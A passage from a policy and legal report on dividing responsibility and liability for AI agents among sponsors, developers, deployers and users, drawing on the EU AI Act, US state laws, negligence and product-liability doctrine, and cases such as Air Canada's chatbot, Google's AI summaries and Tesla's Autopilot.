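The developer then chooses the data and the rewards, and these choices sometimes largely determine what the model can do. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a small model's ability to fix software bugs depended almost entirely on whether it had trained on examples of agents at work. A developer that uses such examples has chosen to build an agent, so it can't treat the resulting skill as an accident, even if it could not have forecast how good the model would be.

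A firm that tests its AI system thoroughly can face more blame than one that does not. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a firm that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim ignorance, while a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself. A duty to test corrects this only if failing to test counts against a firm at least as much as finding a problem does.

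Whoever runs the tests must also decide who receives the results. Most deployers lack the resources to repeat the developer's tests, so they need the results, the test set-up and a list of known failures. A developer has good reason not to publish a method for making its model more dangerous, but it can share the details with a regulator.

The deployer decides separately which tools to add and which permissions to grant. For example, connecting an email account lets an agent write messages, but the deployer still decides whether the agent can send them without approval. Users make smaller decisions of the same kind when they share a password or click "always allow".

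Finally, someone may have to withdraw a capability. The deployer can disconnect a payment card in minutes. The developer can retrain a model or stop serving it, if the model runs on servers the developer controls. Because withdrawal hurts people who rely on the system, the parties should agree in advance who can order it and on what evidence.

Each entry in the table lists what a party usually knows / controls / gains. A dash means that the party usually has no part in the decision.

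| Decision | Sponsor | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Forecasts from the developer / the money and its conditions / profit, or a system it wants | Results of small training runs / what the sponsor sees / the means to train | – | – |
| Training | Progress reports / later payments / a more valuable investment | Data, rewards and loss / nearly every choice / a better model to sell | – | – |
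| Testing | Summaries / whether to pay for outside tests / early warning | The model's results, but not its later uses / how hard to look / evidence for release, or a costly delay | The job, the tools and local conditions / tests of the whole system / fewer failures | Its own past tasks / small trials / a better choice of tasks |
| Disclosing | Business plans and some results / what it demands before paying / less risk of scandal | Known failures and dangerous skills / most of the information / trust, but also criticism | Incidents in use / reports to the developer and users / help with repairs | Bad results it notices / complaints / a remedy |
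| Adding tools | The purpose of the system / what it orders, if it is a client / a more useful system | How well the model uses common tools / which connections it supports / more sales | Which accounts and data the tools reach / the choice of tools / more work done | Its own accounts / whether to connect them / convenience |
| Granting permissions | Usually little / broad policy, if it is a client / lower costs | Typical error rates / default settings / wider use | Who could suffer from a mistake / limits, approvals and supervision / savings on staff | What it wants done / any approvals the deployer leaves to it / time |
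| Withdrawing | The cost of stopping / further funding / protection of its name | Reports from many deployers / hosted models, but not downloaded copies / safety, at the price of revenue | Local failures / its own system / safety, at the price of lost work | Whether it still needs the system / its own use / an end to its own risk |

Reed and colleagues describe a similar split in knowledge, but their "user" is often a firm, such as a bank, that runs an AI system under its own regulator's rules, which makes it a deployer in this report's terms. Such a firm may never learn about the limits the developer has found in the model, because suppliers treat them as confidential. Some risks arise only when one company's model is combined with another's software, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

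A party that makes one of these decisions should therefore have to ask for the information it lacks, and a party that has that information should have to provide it. Before connecting the payment card, the deployer should ask the developer how often the model misreads requests. If the developer won't say, the deployer can still choose not to connect the card.

### The problem of many hands

When many parties contribute to a capability, each can blame the others. Thompson (1980) described this problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called it the *problem of many hands*.

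Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that she found it at four levels. No one person in a software company is responsible for every decision, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning adds to the problem because companies now build on models that other companies trained, each of them also the work of many people. If the original developer never made clear what its model was suitable for, that developer may be partly to blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing such harms is a solvable technical challenge.

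Nissenbaum points out that programmers can escape blame by calling errors inevitable. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some errors really are expected. If a developer advertises a skin-cancer detector as 94% accurate, it can describe any wrong diagnosis as part of the other 6%. But somebody decided that a 6% error rate was low enough for the clinic, and that person can explain why.

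Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that individuals have fewer excuses than they think. A common one is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." AI companies and their investors can often say something similar, since a rival might build the same system a few months later. Thompson replies that this excuse passes responsibility to the other person, who could use the same excuse, so if it is valid, nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If two investors each offer the full price of a training run and the developer takes the first offer, the first investor helped cause the run, even though the second would have paid.

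This seems right about responsibility, but the rival still matters to what a developer should do. If stopping would only leave the work to someone more careless, the developer may have a good reason to continue. It then has to defend that reason, including the claim about the rival, instead of saying it had no choice.

Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a procedure is still responsible if she should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because the company rewarded people for finishing quickly. The same applies to a laboratory whose managers earn bonuses for early releases and then discover that someone cut the testing short.

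Even so, Thompson accepts that the faults of all the individuals may add up to much less than the harm. He would therefore make named people responsible for the design of the organisation itself. They would look for weaknesses in how it makes decisions and correct them or recommend changes, and everyone would know whom to blame if they didn't. These overseers need both knowledge and independence, which tend to conflict. A developer's own safety staff know the model well but depend on the developer for their salaries, while an outside auditor is more independent but usually sees less. Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people, though their duties are precisely defined.

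### What sponsors owe

Sponsors are easy to overlook because they write no code and rarely see the system at work. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman include financiers among the people who shape artificial agents, along with managers, policymakers and journalists, in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017). They reply to Matthias that if nobody can be held responsible for some future machine, it will be because people decided to release it without knowing how it would behave. A sponsor that pays for the release takes part in that decision.

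The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, give the most developed account of investors' responsibilities. The Principles, which are not binding law, distinguish between businesses that cause a harm, those that contribute to it, and those that are only "directly linked" to it through their commercial relationships. A business that causes or contributes to a harm should help repair it, while one that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce it. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2022) says that investors can be directly linked to harms through their holdings in technology companies.

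An investor's responsibility depends more on how it used its investment than on the investment's size. A pension fund that owns a few of a developer's shares through an index fund is at most linked to what the developer's agents do. A venture capital firm that uses its board seat to force a release before the tests are finished has arguably contributed to what they do. A client has arguably contributed too if it orders an agent with access to every customer record when the job requires only a few.

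The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) applies the principles to institutional investors, including pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and venture capital funds. It found that investors learn about harms mainly from companies' own disclosures, media reports and commercial ratings. The ratings mostly record whether a company has a human rights policy and whether it has been in a scandal, which helps little with a model that doesn't exist yet. *Rights-Respecting Investment in Technology Companies*, a briefing from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, says investors have responsibilities at every stage of a company's life, starting when it is a start-up.

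Early investors usually have the most influence but the least information. They can't be expected to forecast a model's abilities better than its developer can, so their main duty is to set conditions that don't depend on a good forecast. They can require outside tests before each payment, a named person who can stop a release, and money set aside for safety work. A small shareholder can do little alone but can vote with others. If every small shareholder uses their size as an excuse, no one takes responsibility, which is the problem Thompson described.

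Governments are sponsors too. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers states and businesses that buy AI without developing it. It focuses mostly on systems built for a single kind of task, and treats the purchase as a key opportunity for a state to prevent harm. But officials often know much less about AI than the companies selling it, and have little time to question their claims. Chile has tried to help by writing standard tender terms that call for fairness statistics and an analysis of bias from suppliers. Terms for buying an agent could also call for its failure rate on the intended job, records of everything it does, and a way to shut it down.

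### Maven and the Minab strike

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says states disclose little or nothing about the AI they use for defence and intelligence. This secrecy makes it hard to assign responsibility, as the dispute over Maven, a US military targeting system from the company Palantir, shows. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped the military hit over 1,000 targets in one day of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. About 120 children died in a strike on a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

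Palantir denies that there is any evidence against its software (*Outlook India*, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*The Next Web*, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

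These statements could all be true. Suppose a military database still listed a building as a barracks years after it had become a school. The software might display the record correctly, the model might summarise it correctly, and an officer might approve the strike in good faith. Each company could say that its product had worked. The error would come from an outdated record that no one had checked.

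The Pentagon was both client and deployer. It holds the target records, the dates of the images and the names of the people who reviewed them. Palantir knows how its software combines and presents these records, and Anthropic knows how Claude performs in the company's own tests. Only the Pentagon can combine all this information, so it has the main duty to investigate and to publish what it safely can. Until it does, outsiders can't check the companies' accounts.

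Amodei's answer also shows that a developer may be unable to find out what its model did, even after a disaster. Military secrecy may make this unavoidable for most of the developer's staff. But before selling a model for military work, a developer can ask for records that a few people with security clearance may inspect. If the client refuses, the developer knows before the sale that it may never learn of the model's failures.

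The weight of a human's final approval also depends on how much time the human had. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Five teams working in parallel would have had about seven minutes for each target, and fifty teams 72 minutes. Planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier. If people reviewed each target properly, Maven was not highly autonomous in the sense used here, but if they mostly accepted its suggestions, it was closer to being highly autonomous than its description implies.

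### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor are for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. The scale ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

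The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, partly because developers choose the design and default settings, which affect everything built on the model. They also gave "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) a 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. They gave people affected by AI only a 2 or 3, although they thought these people and the users were the most vulnerable.

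This fits the upper half of the table, where the developer makes most of the decisions. It is less useful for dividing duties in a particular case, because the experts rated broad risks such as cyberattacks and false information, not specific decisions such as whether a bank's agent may move money. Saeri and colleagues also used a single rating to cover whether an actor ought to deal with a risk, whether it can, and whether it helps cause the risk. A high score may therefore reflect a government's power to pass laws or a developer's role in building the model.

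The study's seven kinds of actor did not include investors or clients, so it doesn't measure how responsible the experts think sponsors are. The closest category was companies that supply computing power or data, and the experts rated their responsibility comparatively low. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may take it. They conclude that developers and governance actors should keep primary responsibility, with the others adding further protection.

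### Duties already in law

The EU AI Act divides most duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. A client that commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name can therefore be a provider without writing any code. An investor that supplies only money has no role in the Act. The Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as targeting.

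The strictest rules for deployers concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data they give it, monitor it, keep its logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A shopping assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 26 would probably not require its deployer to supervise it.

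The rules for general-purpose models, including those inside most agents, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model and give information to companies that build on it. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

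A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its signatories agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also agree to say who in the company oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors them and who checks that the work is done properly.

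AI forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions, so the dates may not be very useful, but the assumptions are more so. If a company writes that it expects a model to be able to break into well-defended networks within a year, it can't easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen this. Naming the people in charge also follows Thompson's advice, although those people still work for the company they are supposed to check.

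California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

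California's law sets a compute threshold on the assumption that training compute predicts which models could be dangerous. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, including some that were the most capable in the world when they were released. Anthropic may still be covered by the law because of another model, but the duties attached to each new frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold.

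These laws contain little about who should let an agent spend money or send email. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers this, but it is only guidance. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, name the humans accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what they need to know. In the table's terms, binding AI law mostly covers training, testing and disclosure, while permissions outside high-risk uses depend largely on voluntary guidance and general law.

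### After someone modifies a model

Many deployers train a model further before using it, and this can make them take on some of the developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if its further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it doesn't have to document the original training again. A company that doesn't know the original figure can instead use a third of the Act's threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

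This rule is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Toolformer, for example, learned to use tools with about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. A company that made a similar change to a modern model would use less than 1/300 of the threshold. Ten companies could also modify a model one after another, each using 10% of the original compute, and apparently none of them would become its provider.

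For high-risk systems, the Act instead uses the kind of change to determine who counts as the provider. A company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants can become a provider without doing any training. This approach suits agents better, because a new tool or purpose can matter more than new weights. It is harder to apply, since people can disagree about what counts as substantial.

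A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies, add a spending limit or see how people use them. The AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. People who modify an open model should answer for their changes. The original developer should still answer for changes it could easily have expected, such as further training to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Since it can't recall the model, it has to do more of its testing before release than the developer of a hosted model, which can continue testing afterwards.

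### Whether these duties assume too much foresight

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation rests on three assumptions that autonomous AI undermines: that firms can predict and control the risks of what they do, that humans make the decisions, and that firms can explain what went wrong. If an agent chooses its own means, all three assumptions may be false for the firm running it. Regulators would then hold the firm accountable for risks it could neither understand nor control.

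This is a serious objection to some duties. A bank can't list every way in which its agent might mistreat a customer, and a checklist from 2024 may omit the one that matters. California's law also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so a developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a new ability.

Other duties need much less foresight. A deployer can limit an agent's spending, keep its logs and suspend it after a warning without predicting which mistake it will make. Reed and colleagues recommend technical limits on what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterwards isn't enough. They also describe regulators who refused to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse. When a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate.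 The data protection regulator replied that choosing to use the system made the authority responsible.

Reed and colleagues propose that an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a human's in the same situation. British law already requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. However, matching humans on average is not enough for agents, because they can fail in ways that people rarely do. An assistant shopping for someone who is baking a cheesecake could make fewer mistakes overall than a human but buy a plane ticket, which a human would be very unlikely to do. The standard would work better if it also required an agent's worst mistakes to be no more frequent or harmful than a person's.

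They also want regulators to reach the suppliers behind a regulated firm, either through contracts or by supervising them directly. Britain's financial regulator makes firms obtain information and access from the companies that run their computer systems, which has led some of those companies to offer special terms for financial customers. AI suppliers may resist promising anything about an agent's behaviour, because they can't predict it either. They could more easily promise to report known failures and changes to the model. Direct supervision is also possible in Britain, where the Treasury can now designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.

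Some risks are hard for any single firm to detect. If many banks use agents built on the same model, the agents may all sell the same asset at once, although no bank planned this and each sale looked reasonable. A bank can test its own agent for years without discovering the problem. Somebody has to collect information from all the banks, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the large AI providers might have to analyze it because regulators lack the expertise. Microsoft, itself a large provider, funded their research. This arrangement would meet Thompson's requirement that overseers be knowledgeable, but not his requirement that they be independent, unless the regulator could obtain the data and check the analysis itself.

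## Assigning liability after harm

Regulators can enforce many of these duties before anything goes wrong. Once a system has caused harm, a court may have to decide who pays. Suppose an accounting firm hires a contractor to move its records into a new database. The contractor gives the job to an agent that runs on another company's model, and the agent deletes the records, which costs the firm $5 million. The firm can sue the contractor, as the deployer, and perhaps the model's developer.

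### The steps of a claim

The firm would probably sue for *negligence*, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It first has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. This is easy against the contractor, which had agreed to look after the records. It is harder against the developer, which never dealt with the firm, because American and British courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is money. The firm then has to show that the defendant breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. It also has to show that the breach caused the loss, and how large the loss was.

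The defendant can then raise defences. For example, if the firm ignored advice to keep its own copies, the court would usually reduce the damages. When several parties are liable, the court either orders each to pay a share or lets the firm collect the whole sum from any of them.

Causation is often the hardest part of an AI liability claim to prove. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through invented cases about cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. It concludes that an expert could struggle to prove what went wrong even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. The network has learned statistical patterns instead of causes, its reasoning is hard to read from its weights, and it may have changed since the accident. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so an expert who repeats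 the job may never see the failure again.

The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over a missing precaution. If the contractor made no backup, the firm only has to show that a backup would have saved the records, which is true regardless of why the agent deleted them.

### How much a defendant must foresee

Foreseeability matters at two points in a negligence case. A company doesn't breach its duty by failing to guard against a risk it had no reason to expect. And even a careless company usually doesn't have to pay for a kind of harm that nobody would have expected from its carelessness.

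For a defendant to be liable, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

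Liability for the same accident can depend on the evidence each claimant presents. A ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf and two ships. In 1961 the wharf's owners lost their case because the trial judge had found that nobody could have expected this oil to burn on water. In 1966 the ships' owners won because their evidence showed that a competent engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire. The court held that a reasonable person doesn't ignore even a small risk if it costs nothing to remove.

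In the accounting firm's case, the contractor needed to foresee only that the agent might destroy records, even if the agent did so by misreading a file name in a way that no tester had imagined. Developers' warnings therefore affect what deployers can foresee. If the developer has published a warning that its model sometimes deletes files, the contractor would struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable.

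### The cost of a precaution

A defendant may foresee a risk and still act reasonably in accepting it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for this. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the loss entirely. If it would work only half the time, the right-hand side is half as large.

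Suppose the contractor had tested its agent 50 times on practice records and seen no deletions. A full backup, checked by staff, would have cost $200,000 and prevented the $5 million loss. The backup is therefore worth its cost if P, the probability of the loss without it, is above 4%.

The observed failure rate is zero, but 50 runs don't show that a deletion is impossible. One common estimate, Laplace's rule, adds an imaginary failure and an imaginary success to the results:

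P = (0 + 1)/(50 + 2) ≈ 1.9%

The 1.9% estimate gives an expected loss of about $96,000, so the contractor was not negligent. But the 95% upper bound for 50 clean runs is 5.8%, which gives an expected loss of about $290,000 and makes the contractor negligent on the same facts. A court that uses 1.9% leaves the accounting firm to bear the uncertainty remaining after the test, while one that uses 5.8% shifts it to the contractor.

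| Clean runs | Expected loss, best estimate | Expected loss, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $417,000 | $1,290,000 |
| 50 | $96,000 | $290,000 |
| 74 | $66,000 | $198,000 |
| 300 | $17,000 | $50,000 |

The two standards give different results only if the contractor has done between 23 and 73 clean runs. With fewer runs, even the best estimate of the risk is high enough to require the backup, so a deployer can't avoid liability by testing very little. With more runs, even the upper bound is too low to require it.

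The best estimate seems a fairer starting point than 5.8%, which is the highest rate the test could not rule out and is probably well above the true one. A claimant also has to prove negligence, so uncertainty tends to count against the victim. The firm could argue that the contractor should have done 24 more runs, which might have cost very little, but it would then have to prove causation. If the true failure rate was 1.9%, those runs had only about a 37% chance of showing a deletion, so the firm couldn't prove that they would probably have changed anything.

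The formula also treats a 1.9% chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $96,000. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million might sensibly pay much more than $96,000 to avoid the risk. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and juries usually decide what a reasonable company would have done. The figures still show that a perfect test record can support either verdict.

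### Liability without negligence

Under *strict liability*, a person who does something dangerous for their own benefit pays if the danger causes harm, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Under *product liability*, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness either, but does have to prove that the product was defective. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

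Strict liability would make the contractor pay for the deleted records even after a thousand clean runs. Because the contractor would expect to pay for every loss, it would estimate P beforehand, with better information than a judge, and the court would no longer need to. It would buy the backup if it thought the risk was above 4%. It would also have a reason to give the job to people if the agent was too risky even with precautions, a choice that negligence law does little to encourage.

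Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the best-known case for applying strict liability to advanced AI. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should treat the training and release of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. In October 2026, he warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might still leave nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

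Weil also wants to deter disasters so large that no company could pay for them. A developer facing a possible $100 billion loss will go bankrupt long before it has paid, so the threat of damages covers only part of the risk. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same conduct has a probability q of causing an accident the company can pay for, and a probability p of causing a catastrophe of size C, the extra damages D should satisfy

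q × D = p × C

Suppose q is 1%, p is 1 in 100,000 and C is $100 billion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million, so a court would add $1 million / 0.01 = $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident. The developer would then face the full expected cost of its conduct in advance.

The weak point is p, because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate it. An error of a factor of ten would turn the $100 million into $10 million or $1 billion. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first. Another objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, makes the related argument that manufacturers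 in general will abandon new safety features if courts turn them into insurers of every injury involving their products.

These objections are much stronger for an agent that books meetings than for one that can break into power stations. Strict liability could apply only to the more dangerous systems, as it traditionally does with animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework in which Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw this comparison, sorting systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and an AI system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, both of which have owners who can pay. Their "wolves" are dangerous systems that nobody controls. Liability works badly for these systems, but it could still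 apply to whoever released them.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the earlier rules. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

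The Directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company can count as a product's manufacturer if it commissions the product or sells it under its own name. A sponsor that commissions an AI agent may therefore be liable as a manufacturer, but the Directive doesn't make an investor liable just for supplying money.

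Only people, not companies, can claim under these rules. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could therefore claim. The accounting firm could not, because it is a company, and neither could the customer whose shopping assistant bought a plane ticket, because that customer lost only money. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on fault-based claims about AI in 2025, so claims for other losses still depend mostly on national law.

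Under the Directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias's argument that nobody could be responsible for what such machines learn.

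Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would therefore have trouble using the defence, while one that has released weights for others to modify has a better chance.

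The law also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own staff's ignorance. The test applies at release and for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish in June a way to find a flaw, the developer of a hosted model probably can't use this defence for harm the flaw causes in September.

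This standard is stricter than negligence. If a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, a reasonable company might not do the hundreds of thousands of runs needed to find it. The fault would still be discoverable, though, so the defence would probably fail. Courts will have to decide the limits of this standard, since almost any software fault can be found with unlimited time. National laws may also restrict the defence for some products.

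The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. These presumptions, which the defendant can rebut, address the problem that Fernández Llorca and colleagues identified, and may matter more in practice than removing the need to prove fault.

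### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316 prohibits defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm and they did not. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. The contractor could cite its 50 tests as evidence of care, even though it could not argue that the agent deleted the records on its own. The law therefore has little effect on a defendant's honest claim that the harm surprised it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316.

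Air Canada tried a version of the defence before any such law existed. The chatbot on its website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is convincing, since the airline controlled its website and could have checked what the chatbot told customers about fares.

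A German court reached a similar result without needing to find fault. In LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained that Google's AI summaries had connected them to subscription scams. The summaries had confused them with other businesses, and none of the linked web pages made that connection. The Munich regional court issued an injunction on 28 May 2026. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the prohibited claims.

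Google argued that it was only showing information from other websites, and that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that the summaries were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. It also pointed out that the publishers had nobody else to sue over the false claims, because the websites had never made them. PPC Land adds that, according to the judgment, Google did not check the summaries against their sources even after the publishers complained through its online form.

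The ruling does not yet set a general rule about damages, which the publishers did not request. German law allows an injunction against a person who causes this kind of interference, whether or not they were at fault, because the purpose is to prevent it from happening again. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that other German courts are moving in the same direction. A Hamburg court applied similar reasoning to a claim that a chatbot had made up, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice will consider the subject in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

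### Dividing the damages

Air Canada and Google were the only defendants in their cases. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a human and a machine both contributed to the harm. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

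In August 2025 a jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the verdict against Tesla to about $243 million. The driver had already settled with the victims, according to CBT News.

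The victims' lawyers pointed to three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that such features were not standard in 2019, that no car of the time would have prevented the crash, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge available when it was made. But a company can take a precaution like the first one, limiting where drivers can use the system, without predicting any particular crash.

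Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the federal appeals court in July, when the Chamber filed its brief. The appeal could change the total more than any dispute about percentages, because punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. If the court removed only those, Tesla would owe $42.6 million.

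Under the EU's new rules, a court would not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court valued the losses at the same $129 million and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all of it and could then try to recover part from the driver. Few drivers could pay $86 million, so the victims bear the shortfall under Florida's method and the manufacturer bears it under the EU's.

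### Blame and control

Juries use their judgment to divide responsibility, and the shares they assign may not match how much control each party had. Madeleine Clare Elish named one such pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose confused pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves after the autopilot disconnected.

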